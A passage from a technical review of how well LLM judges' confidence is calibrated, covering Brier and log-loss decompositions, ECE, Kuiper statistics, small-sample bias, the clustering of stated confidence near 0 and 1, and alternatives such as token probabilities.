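| G | 0 | 0.247 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

This explains why the two scores differ on E. A judge beats a constant forecast at the base rate exactly when its resolution exceeds its reliability term. E's resolution exceeds its reliability term under the Brier score (0.090 against 0.036) but not under log loss (0.193 against 0.429). If E gave 1 and 0 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, its reliability term under log loss would be infinite, but its resolution, which is the mutual information, would still be 0.193.

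Bröcker also proved that a forecast computed from another forecast cannot have more resolution than the original on any strictly proper score. E and R can each be computed from the other, so they have equal resolution on every such score. Merging G's groups in pairs (0.95 with 0.7, and 0.3 with 0.05) gives R's two groups of 50, with 40 and 10 correct answers, but G's four groups cannot be recovered from R's two. G therefore has at least as much resolution as R on any strictly proper score. Bröcker's result does not extend to the total score of a miscalibrated forecast. C can be computed from E, for example, but still has the better log loss. The result also does not rank two judges when neither's forecasts can be computed from the other's. In that case, which judge has more resolution may depend on the score.

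### What bins do to the decomposition

Grouping answers by exact probability works for a judge that uses only a few round numbers. But token probabilities rarely repeat, so nearly every answer would be alone in its group, and the share correct in that group would be 0 or 1. Resolution would then equal uncertainty, and reliability would equal the whole Brier score, even for a judge with no information. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows more generally that decomposing the score on a finite sample overstates how much recalibration could improve it.

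The usual remedy is to put nearby probabilities into one bin and use the bin's average probability as p_k. As Siegert explains, the three terms then add up to the Brier score of those averages, which is generally not the judge's own score. If G's probabilities are split into two bins at 0.5, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2. Reliability is then 0 and resolution is 0.09, the same as for R, and the terms add up to 0.160, although G's Brier score is 0.145.

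Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe derived the missing amount in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. It is the variance of the probabilities within the bins minus twice their covariance with the outcomes, which for G is 0.015 − 0.030 = −0.015. Both terms are zero when all the probabilities in each bin are equal, and the three-part split is exact only in that case. In their example, 4,928 seasonal forecasts of Pacific sea temperature had a Brier score of 0.19, and with few bins the three terms gave a total up to 25% too high.

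There is no agreement on whether the leftover amount belongs in resolution or reliability. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution, which restores G's resolution to 0.105. Siegert's score differences include it in reliability, which would give G a reliability of −0.015, a value that looks impossible. A negative value means that replacing the judge's probabilities with bin averages made them worse. Siegert then keeps the original probabilities, which again gives G a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.105.

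Bins can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a judge gives 0.81 to 50 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 0.89 to another 50, of which 40 are correct. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average probability and the share correct are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero even though every probability is off by nine percentage points. *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves that, for the Brier score, binning lowers the calibration loss in this way and raises the "grouping loss", the loss from giving the same probability to answers with different chances of being correct.

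Some estimators compare each probability, rather than the bin average, with the share correct in the bin. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes one for log loss. Wide bins then cause the opposite error. With the same two bins, this estimator would give G a calibration error of 0.071, because it counts the useful difference between 0.95 and 0.7 as miscalibration.

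### ECE, the Kuiper statistic and smoothed ECE

ECE uses the same gaps as the reliability term but takes their absolute values instead of their squares. Of the four judges, E has an ECE of 0.19 and the others have 0. ECE has no counterpart to resolution, so the simplest way to get a perfect ECE is to imitate C. Afrin and Shihab make the Brier score and log loss their main measures and ECE a secondary one, so that a constant, uninformative judge cannot look strong.

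Taking absolute values also hides whether the error is spread out or concentrated. A judge that is off by 0.02 everywhere has an ECE of 0.02, and so does a judge that is off by 0.20 on a tenth of the answers and exact on the rest. Their reliability terms are 0.0004 and 0.004. If the second judge's errors fall on the answers it rates highest, it is far more dangerous for an overseer who accepts only those answers.

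The Kuiper statistic avoids bins. As *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) defines it, the researcher sorts the answers from the lowest probability to the highest and keeps a running total of outcome minus probability, divided by the number of answers:

C_k = (1/n) Σ (y_j − p_j), summed over the first k answers.

The Kuiper statistic is the highest value the total reaches minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. For E, the total climbs to 0.095 over the 50 answers it gave 0.01, because ten of them were correct, compared with an expected 0.5. The total then falls back to zero over the 50 answers E gave 0.99, so E's statistic is 0.095. In the example with 0.81 and 0.89, the statistic is 0.045, so it detects the error that the single bin missed.

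A few details decide whether two Kuiper values are comparable:

- The definition assumes that no two probabilities are equal. Stated confidences repeat constantly, and the order within a tie is arbitrary. Recording the total only at the end of each group of ties removes that arbitrariness, and the figures for E use this rule.
- The result depends on which probability goes in. If the input is E's confidence in its own verdict, it is 0.99 on all 100 answers with 80 verdicts right, and the statistic doubles to 0.19. ECE is 0.19 either way.
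- Radharapu and colleagues, who use Kuiper values as their main measure of several ways of reading a judge's confidence, multiply each term by the confidence itself. Errors at high confidence then count more. This suits a system that keeps only confident verdicts, but the values are not comparable with unweighted ones.

Kuiper and ECE can rank methods differently. For one 8-billion-parameter judge on JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues found almost the same ECE for stated confidence (0.188) and agreement across repeated samples (0.193), but Kuiper was 0.205 for stated confidence and 0.077 for agreement. Overconfidence in one range and underconfidence in another would produce this pattern, because the errors partly cancel in the running total. So would errors at low confidence, because the weights reduce their effect.

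*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) argues for dropping ECE altogether. ECE's value changes significantly with the choice of bins, and bins narrow enough to catch fine detail contain so few answers that ECE needs far more data than the Kuiper statistic to detect the same miscalibration. This is a strong case for using Kuiper to decide whether a judge is miscalibrated, but Kuiper is less helpful for describing the miscalibration. If a judge alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence at neighbouring probabilities, the errors cancel and Kuiper's running total stays near zero. The size of the statistic also can't be read directly as an average gap.

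Błasiok and Nakkiran's smoothed ECE, which Berta and colleagues report alongside ordinary ECE, replaces bins with a weighted moving average. Each answer counts most at its own probability and progressively less at probabilities further away, so a change from 0.799 to 0.801 no longer moves an answer into another bin. The smoothing width replaces the bin width, and Błasiok and Nakkiran's method sets it from the data by choosing the width that equals the resulting error. Smoothed ECE measures only reliability, and smoothing can still average away opposite errors that lie close together.

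All these measures can miss miscalibration within a subset of cases. Suppose the 100 answers include 50 long ones, of which 35 are correct, and 50 short ones, of which 15 are correct. C is calibrated overall but off by 20 percentage points on each kind. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proves a similar point using a constant 0.5 predictor, and it measures judges by their worst Kuiper value across groups defined by answer order, length and the model family that wrote the answers. This worst value needs caution because the more groups there are, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance.

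### AUROC and the effect of recalibration

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half.

| Judge | ECE | Kuiper | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.80 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A strictly increasing recalibration map, such as temperature scaling or Platt scaling with a positive slope, cannot change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions and their ties, and the map preserves both. The map also leaves resolution unchanged, since it changes only the probability assigned to each group.

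Recalibration maps that create ties can change AUROC. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing function to the labels, and this function usually has flat stretches, which give the same value to answers that the judge scored differently. Clipping does the same at the extremes. AUROC can also change when a developer fits separate maps for different tasks and then pools the results, because a maths answer and a coding answer can swap order even though the AUROC within each task stays the same.

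AUROC is similar to resolution, but it also depends on whether the judge gives higher probabilities to the groups that are correct more often. Suppose a judge reversed R's probabilities and gave 0.2 to the group with 80% correct and 0.8 to the group with 20% correct. Its resolution would still be 0.09, because the groups' accuracy would differ by the same amount, but its AUROC would be 0.20 and its reliability term 0.36. High resolution can therefore reflect information that users can't apply until they learn what the judge's probabilities mean. A high AUROC shows that the probabilities are mostly in the right order, but AUROC doesn't measure how far apart they are.

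### How noisy are these measures in small samples?

A perfectly calibrated judge almost never has a measured ECE of zero. Even if exactly 70% of answers like these are correct in the long run, six of them might include three correct answers or six. The gap counts as positive either way, so chance always pushes ECE upwards. For judge G, with a fifth of the answers at 0.95, three tenths at 0.7, three tenths at 0.3 and a fifth at 0.05, the measured ECE behaves as follows:

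| Answers | Average measured ECE | Standard deviation | True ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.123 | 0.051 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0 |

With 20 answers, the ECE of G, a perfectly calibrated judge, averages 0.123 instead of zero, as if its probabilities were off by about 12 percentage points. Afrin and Shihab tested each transfer on 24 answers in four bins and, for this reason, interpret their binned results only in aggregate. Averaging over many transfers reduces the scatter but doesn't remove the upward bias.

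The ECE depends as much on the number of bins as on the number of answers. For 100 answers from a calibrated judge whose probabilities all lie close to 0.8, the ECE averages about 0.07 with five equal bins and about 0.13 with 20. Using fewer bins reduces this noise but hides more real miscalibration, so an ECE can be too high or too low, depending on which effect is larger. Papers also differ in where they put the bins. Radharapu and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, which groups all probabilities between 0.9 and 1 together, whereas Afrin and Shihab give each bin the same number of answers.

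The parts of the Brier score are also biased in small samples, though their total is not. On 20 answers, G's measured reliability averages 0.026, nearly three-quarters of E's true 0.036. Measured resolution is also too high and measured uncertainty slightly too low, and these errors cancel in the total. When every answer in a group has the same probability, a simple correction subtracts s_k(1 − s_k)/(n_k − 1) from the squared gap, where s_k is the observed share. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) derives a debiased estimator for binned data. Corrected values can be negative, and replacing those with zero would bring back some of the bias.

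It helps to compare a judge's ECE with what a calibrated judge would have scored on the same cases. To estimate this, the researcher treats the judge's probabilities as true, draws random outcomes from them a few thousand times, and computes the ECE each time. If G had a measured ECE of 0.08 on 100 answers, it would be about one standard deviation above the average for a calibrated judge, which is weak evidence of miscalibration. An ordinary bootstrap interval is a poor substitute because ECE cannot fall below zero and resampling adds more noise. The interval therefore tends to be too high and can exclude zero even for a perfectly calibrated judge.

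To check whether a Kuiper statistic is larger than chance would produce, *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* divides it by the noise scale (1/n)√Σ p_j(1 − p_j). For a calibrated judge in large samples, this ratio behaves like the range of a Brownian motion, a random walk with infinitely small steps, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). That range averages about 1.6 and exceeds 2.5 only 5% of the time. E's noise scale on 100 answers is 0.010, so its statistic of 0.095 is more than nine times the noise scale, far more than chance would explain. For a judge that gives 0.8 and 0.2, the noise scale is 0.040 and chance could produce the same 0.095, so a claim of 80% takes much more data to refute than a claim of near-certainty.

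### Repeated items, unreadable replies and disputed labels

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but a dataset often has fewer independent cases than rows. If eight judges each assess the same 40 answers, they produce 320 judgments, but one misleading answer may fool all eight judges. If the judges' errors on the same answer have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average error is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 times as large as for independent judgments. The 320 judgments then carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. The same problem arises when a dataset includes several answers to one question, or when a researcher samples one judge repeatedly.

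The solution is to resample whole clusters. For one judge, that means drawing questions at random with replacement and keeping all the rows for each question drawn. Afrin and Shihab's 448 transfers come from only eight judges and eight tasks, so they resample judges and tasks together. They found a correlation of 0.25 between the accuracy gap separating two tasks and how badly a recalibration map carried over, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. Treating the transfers as independent would have narrowed the interval to roughly 0.16 to 0.33, hiding the possibility that there is no correlation.

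Replies that a program cannot read also affect reliability and resolution. Suppose 20% of E's replies are unreadable at random and the researcher records them as 0.5. Half of those answers are correct, so that group is perfectly calibrated. E's ECE appears to improve, falling from 0.19 to 0.152, but its resolution falls from 0.090 to 0.072. Dropping the replies instead risks leaving only the easy answers. A paper should therefore report how often replies failed, since a judge with many failures is less useful however the researcher scores them.

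Replies that the program reads wrongly are harder to notice. Afrin and Shihab's rule takes the first number in the reply and limits it to the range from 0 to 1. Applied literally, it would turn both "85%" and any reply that starts with a list number into 1. Their prompt asks for a single decimal, which should make such errors rare, but a few could make a judge look very overconfident under log loss. Reading the raw replies behind the most extreme probabilities is an easy way to check for them.

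Some labels have no single right value. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the judge gives A a probability of 0.7. If each label comes from one randomly chosen person, A wins 70% of the time and the judge is calibrated. If the label is the majority vote of three people, A wins 78% of the time, and with a very large panel it wins almost always. The same judge looks underconfident by about eight points with three voters and about thirty with the large panel, although its output and people's preferences are the same.

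Single-person labels also limit how low the Brier score can go. When people split 70 to 30 on a comparison, no judge can have an expected score below 0.21 on it. Murphy's decomposition counts both this disagreement and information the judge overlooked as missing resolution. With several labels per item, a researcher can separate the two by comparing the judge's probability with the share of people who chose each answer. That share is noisy when there are few raters, so the comparison needs the same kind of correction as a small bin.

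## Why does a judge's stated confidence cluster near 0 and 1?

The simplest way to get a probability from a judge is to ask for a verdict and a confidence in that verdict. The stated confidence is usually high, and often a round value such as 90% or 95%. A confidence of 95% in the verdict "incorrect" means a 0.05 probability that the answer is correct, so a judge that is confident in both verdicts gives probabilities that are mostly near 0 or 1.

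### Overconfidence on JudgeBench

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. They measured confidence in three ways:

- For stated confidence, the judge picked the better answer and gave a score from 0 to 100.
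- For voting, the judge assessed each pair ten times with some randomness in its output, and its confidence was the share of votes for the majority verdict.
- For token probability, they took the probabilities the judge assigned to the two options, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the larger one.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Log loss with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
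| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 1.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 6.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 7.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 0.474 | 0.45 | 2.75 | 9.49 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.71 | 3.01 | 6.69 |

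All the columns except the last use stated confidence. Ten of the 14 judges did worse on both scores than a judge that always says 50%, which would score 0.25 and 0.693.

The judges' confidence varied much less than their accuracy. A judge's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the judge is overconfident in every bin. The sum is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the judges and 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is 89% for both Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o, although Qwen3-235B was right 77% of the time and GPT-4o only 50%. Most of the difference in ECE between these judges therefore seems to come from differences in their accuracy.

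GPT-4.1's scores fell mostly in a narrow range. About 74% were within 15 points of an end of the scale and 38% were within 10 points, but only 1% were within 5 points. Nearly three-quarters were therefore almost certainly between 85 and 95, since a judge choosing between two answers has little reason to state a confidence below 50. Of the verdicts with scores within 10 points of an end, 83% were right.

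Six judges scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and Mistral Nemo's 20% is far too low to be bad luck. Tian and colleagues do not explain these scores. They could result from counting unreadable replies as errors, or from showing each pair in both orders and requiring the same verdict both times. In either case, the ECE of these judges would partly measure something other than overconfidence.

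Tian and colleagues also report ECE with equally filled bins, the gap in the single worst bin, and a new measure called the TH-Score. The TH-Score uses only the verdicts whose confidence is within 10 points of 0 or 100:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in that range.

(The published values are half of what this formula gives.) An overconfident judge can score better than a perfectly calibrated one. A judge that states a confidence of 100 for every verdict and is right 80% of the time scores 35, while one that states 80 for the same verdicts scores 0.

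Tian and colleagues tried to fix this by having one model read several judges' verdicts, scores and explanations before giving its own verdict. Qwen3-235B's ECE fell to 0.064 in this role, but its accuracy also rose by nine points, which is enough to explain the improvement even if its confidence didn't drop. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed the same and its ECE rose to 0.441.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, studied how well 15 models estimate the chance that their own answers are correct. This is a test of answering, so it may not carry over to judging, but the models report their confidence in the same way. The benchmark has 200 unpublished questions with four options each, in four equal groups: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of specific words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour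 of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score (0.103), and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst (0.367). Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale, and its answers were correct more often when its confidence was higher. Flash-Lite's stated confidence had two peaks, one between 80 and 100 and one near 25, which the researchers had defined in the prompt as guessing at random among the four options.

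Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. This comparison makes them look worse than they are, because the Brier score depends on the share of correct answers. A fairer comparison is with a forecast that always states the model's overall accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
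| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, only Flash-Lite clearly fails. Two of the five do better than the constant forecast, so their confidence contains some useful information.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, although it also depends on resolution and accuracy. The two leading models tied on the Brier score, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086) and Gemini 3.1 Pro the higher accuracy (82.7% against 76.0%). The human baseline had the lowest ECE of all, 0.053, but it consists of one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

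### Results from later in 2026

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the clustering of judges directly. Ten models judged whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. If q_b is the share of cases in bin b and there are B equal-width bins, the spread is

(1/√B) Σ √q_b.

The spread is 1 when the cases are evenly distributed over the scale. With ten bins, a judge that put half its cases in one bin and half in another would have a spread of 0.45. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a spread of 0.46, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's was slightly wider at 0.53. GPT-5.4 had a spread of 0.67 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.82. All four were about equally accurate, so a good judge doesn't need to cluster its confidence strongly. A wide spread doesn't guarantee good calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.127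 for GPT-5.4 and 0.131 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Models from the summer of 2026 were much better calibrated on at least one task, judging whether portraits were real (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026).

Llama 4 Maverick, tested in June, had an average confidence of 87.5% but a balanced accuracy of 58.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, the two figures differed by 0.1 points. But the July models' confidence was at most 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so it was still a weak guide to whether a particular answer was right.

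A related model was highly overconfident on a harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and then give its probability of settling each one. It tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it did settle. Part of the overconfidence may come from the selection, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

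*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging which of several texts a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the verdict was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so stated confidence depended more on the model than on the case.

### Round numbers

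People tend to write 90 or 95 rather than 88 or 93, and models trained on their text may pick up the habit. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, which it did on 42% of the questions, and was right on 85% of those.

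Dai and Wang then changed the scale. Multiples of five still made up 77% of GPT-5.2's replies on a scale from 0 to 73, down from 94%. They made up 58% to 68% of each model's replies on a scale from 3 to 38, where about a fifth of the numbers are multiples of five. Between 9% and 21% of replies on that scale were clearly outside the permitted range. In Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, the two models whose token probabilities Dai and Wang could inspect, more than 90% of the probability among the top candidates was on multiples of five. Dai and Wang attribute this preference to how often such numbers occur in training text. That explanation fits the results but remains an inference.

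A preference for round numbers explains why a model writes 95 instead of 93, but not why it avoids 50, 60 and 70, which are just as round. Another of Dai and Wang's experiments suggests that models also favor high numbers. When the scale ran from 60 ("no confidence") to 100, their replies stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. Replacing the usual scale with one from 0 to 20 lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.15 to 0.11.

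### Training that rewards confidence

Training on human preferences could explain why judges often state high confidence. In this kind of training, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores are then used to train the language model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-3-8B and Tulu-2-7B models before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the models gave a range of confidence values before this training and mostly values near the top of the scale after it.

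Leng and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. They added a high confidence score to one copy of each answer and a low score to another. The reward models they tested gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, whether the answer was good or bad. A language model trained on such rewards gets a higher reward for stating 9 out of 10 than 3 out of 10, even when it is wrong.

People may cause this bias more by disliking hedged answers than by liking confident ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, those with expressions of certainty 0.82, and those with expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human preference data, expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the answers people rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%), but people tended to reject answers with expressions of doubt.

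These experiments used small or old models. Other kinds of training can have a similar effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards only for correct answers, without using human preferences. The model's ECE fell slightly on maths, from 0.344 to 0.315, but rose on general reasoning, from 0.469 to 0.515. Rewarding only correctness does not penalise a model for stating high confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

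Rewarding calibration can reduce calibration error, but it may not remove the clustering. Before such training, the small models Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B gave a confidence below 0.5 on fewer than 5% of their attempts at maths problems, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too. Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' Brier-score reward. During training, ECE fell, but the model still used only a few confidence values, and its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

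A judge's stated confidence clusters near 0 and 1 because reinforcement learning only reinforces outputs that the model tries. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected update towards a confidence value is proportional to the probability that the model states it. Suppose 0.6 is the right confidence, but the model states 0.95 on 99% of its attempts and 0.6 on the other 1%. The expected reward is −0.24 for stating 0.6 and −0.3625 for stating 0.95. The update towards 0.6 is its probability times its advantage over the average reward, or 0.01 × 0.121 = 0.0012. If the model stated each value half the time, the update would be 0.5 × 0.061 = 0.031, about 25 times as large.

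Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by first training the model on examples that covered the whole confidence scale. After the same reinforcement learning, the peaks were flatter and ECE on maths was 0.086 instead of 0.145.

*Wired for Overconfidence* also provides some evidence from inside the models. It identifies a small set of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct, and adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. All the models tested had already been instruction-trained, so the study can't show whether that training created these components or only strengthened them.

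### Committing to a verdict

A judge usually states its confidence after choosing a verdict, so the number may reflect how firmly it has committed to that verdict. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this idea by having models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to send it to a user or say "I don't know".

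Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC of numerical confidence for correctness was between 0.51 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC for the later decision was typically 0.20 higher. Token probabilities showed no consistent gap. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which all four models got fewer than half the answers right.

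Kumaran also found a signal inside Gemma 4 that predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, before it had been told it would have to decide. Changing the model's internal state along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often it withheld its answer. This supports the view that stated confidence and the decision to withhold share a cause, though the models were assessing their own answers, while a judge assesses another system's.

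The JudgeBench votes suggest that judges commit firmly to one verdict too. If all ten votes agreed on every pair, a judge's Brier score would equal its error rate. GPT-4.1's Brier score with voting was 0.346 and its error rate was 0.369, so it usually gave the same verdict on a pair each time. The judge wrote no number when voting, so a habit of writing round numbers cannot explain this. Extreme confidence doesn't require written reasoning either, because Tian and colleagues' prompt put the confidence score before the explanation, and models such as GPT-4.1 don't reason before replying.

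If early commitment were the main cause, making a judge argue both sides before its verdict should greatly reduce the clustering. Hsiao tried this and found only a small effect. In the five newer models, arguing both sides widened the spread by 2.1 percentage points and left ECE almost unchanged. Free-form reasoning slightly narrowed the spread when added to a prompt that already warned against overconfidence. The warning that the judge had been consistently overconfident in the past widened the spread by 11.6 points and lowered ECE by 3.6 points, so the judges could evidently use more of the scale than they did by default. However, the warning doesn't depend on the judge's actual record, so it could make a well-calibrated judge underconfident.

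### The role of judge

The task of judging may itself encourage firm verdicts. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and Mistral 7B on questions that people disagree about, such as moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Each model answered the questions directly and also judged pairs of short arguments for opposite answers. It could stay neutral by calling a question debatable when answering, or by declaring a tie when judging.

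All five models gave neutral replies less often when comparing two arguments than when answering a question directly. On controversial questions, the share of neutral replies fell by 79 to 96 percentage points. On questions about cause and effect, it fell less, by 10 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 57 for Mistral 7B.

The format of the judging task also mattered. When judges scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, with equal scores counted as neutral, Claude 3.5 Haiku was more neutral than it had been as an answerer on four of the seven types of question, by as much as 62 points. Asking a judge to compare arguments therefore seems to push it towards taking a side more than asking it to rate each one does.

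This is only indirect evidence about confidence, because Radharapu and colleagues recorded which side a judge took, and a judge can take a side with only 55% confidence. The judges also read arguments that the answerers did not see, and one argument can be better than another even when the question is debatable. The study shows that a model's caution as an answerer may not carry over to judging, but it does not show that judging makes stated confidence more extreme.

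### Effects on measurement

Clustering makes a judge's probabilities less useful for decisions. In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 21% of those answers were wrong. Even the strictest threshold would accept all the answers rated 100, including the wrong ones. A recalibration map could convert the 100 to a probability of 0.79, but it could not identify which answers were wrong.

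This clustering also makes ECE depend heavily on the choice of bins. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins containing equal numbers of cases, although its answers and confidence were the same. Grouping cases by their exact stated confidence would avoid this problem.

A wrong answer given with complete confidence has infinite log loss, so the average depends on the lowest probability allowed in the calculation. About 14% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of 100. These answers would add 0.66 to its average log loss if the lowest probability allowed were 0.01, and 1.98 if it were one in a million. On JudgeBench, Claude Sonnet 4 was equally accurate with stated confidence and with voting, but its log loss was 0.69 with stated confidence and 6.12 with voting, because unanimous votes count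 as complete certainty.

A judge that nearly always states the same high confidence looks well calibrated only on cases easy enough for its accuracy to match. When GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on school maths problems and 81% on questions about common misconceptions. After training with the Brier-score reward, Qwen3-8B was 39 percentage points less accurate on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

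## Do token probabilities, repeated sampling or internal probes give better confidence?

A developer can get a probability in four ways besides asking a judge for one. Three use a single judge, and the fourth combines several.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per case | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text output | One reply | None |
| Token probability | Probabilities of the verdict tokens | One reply | None |
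| Repeated sampling | Text output | One reply per sample, often ten | None |
| Linear probe | The model's internal activations | One reply and a trivial calculation | Thousands in the main study |
| Panel | Text output of every judge | One reply per judge | Tens to hundreds, to fit the weights |

A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Studies also disagree about which signal is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better signal can change with how the researcher measures it, even when the answers stay the same. It therefore helps to check whether a method improves resolution or only reliability, since recalibration could repair reliability but not resolution.

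### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the judge must reply "A" or "B", the developer can read the probabilities for the verdict token. Suppose "A" gets 0.62, "B" gets 0.27 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.11. The judge's probability that A is better is then 0.62/(0.62 + 0.27), or about 0.70.

Earlier work cited in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found token probabilities well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. For models trained with reinforcement learning, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is usually worse than token probabilities.

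Token probabilities also help when the judge gives scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of answers that people had already compared. In one setting, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. The usual method takes the most likely score, and the alternative takes the mean of the scores weighted by their probabilities. If one answer gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and the other gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4, the most likely scores tie at 7, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6.

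Across all models and settings, the mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Most of the gain came from breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, that adds about 3.7 percentage points, nearly all of the rise in accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Using a scale with 99 possible scores instead of nine didn't prevent ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs, perhaps because models tend to give round numbers.

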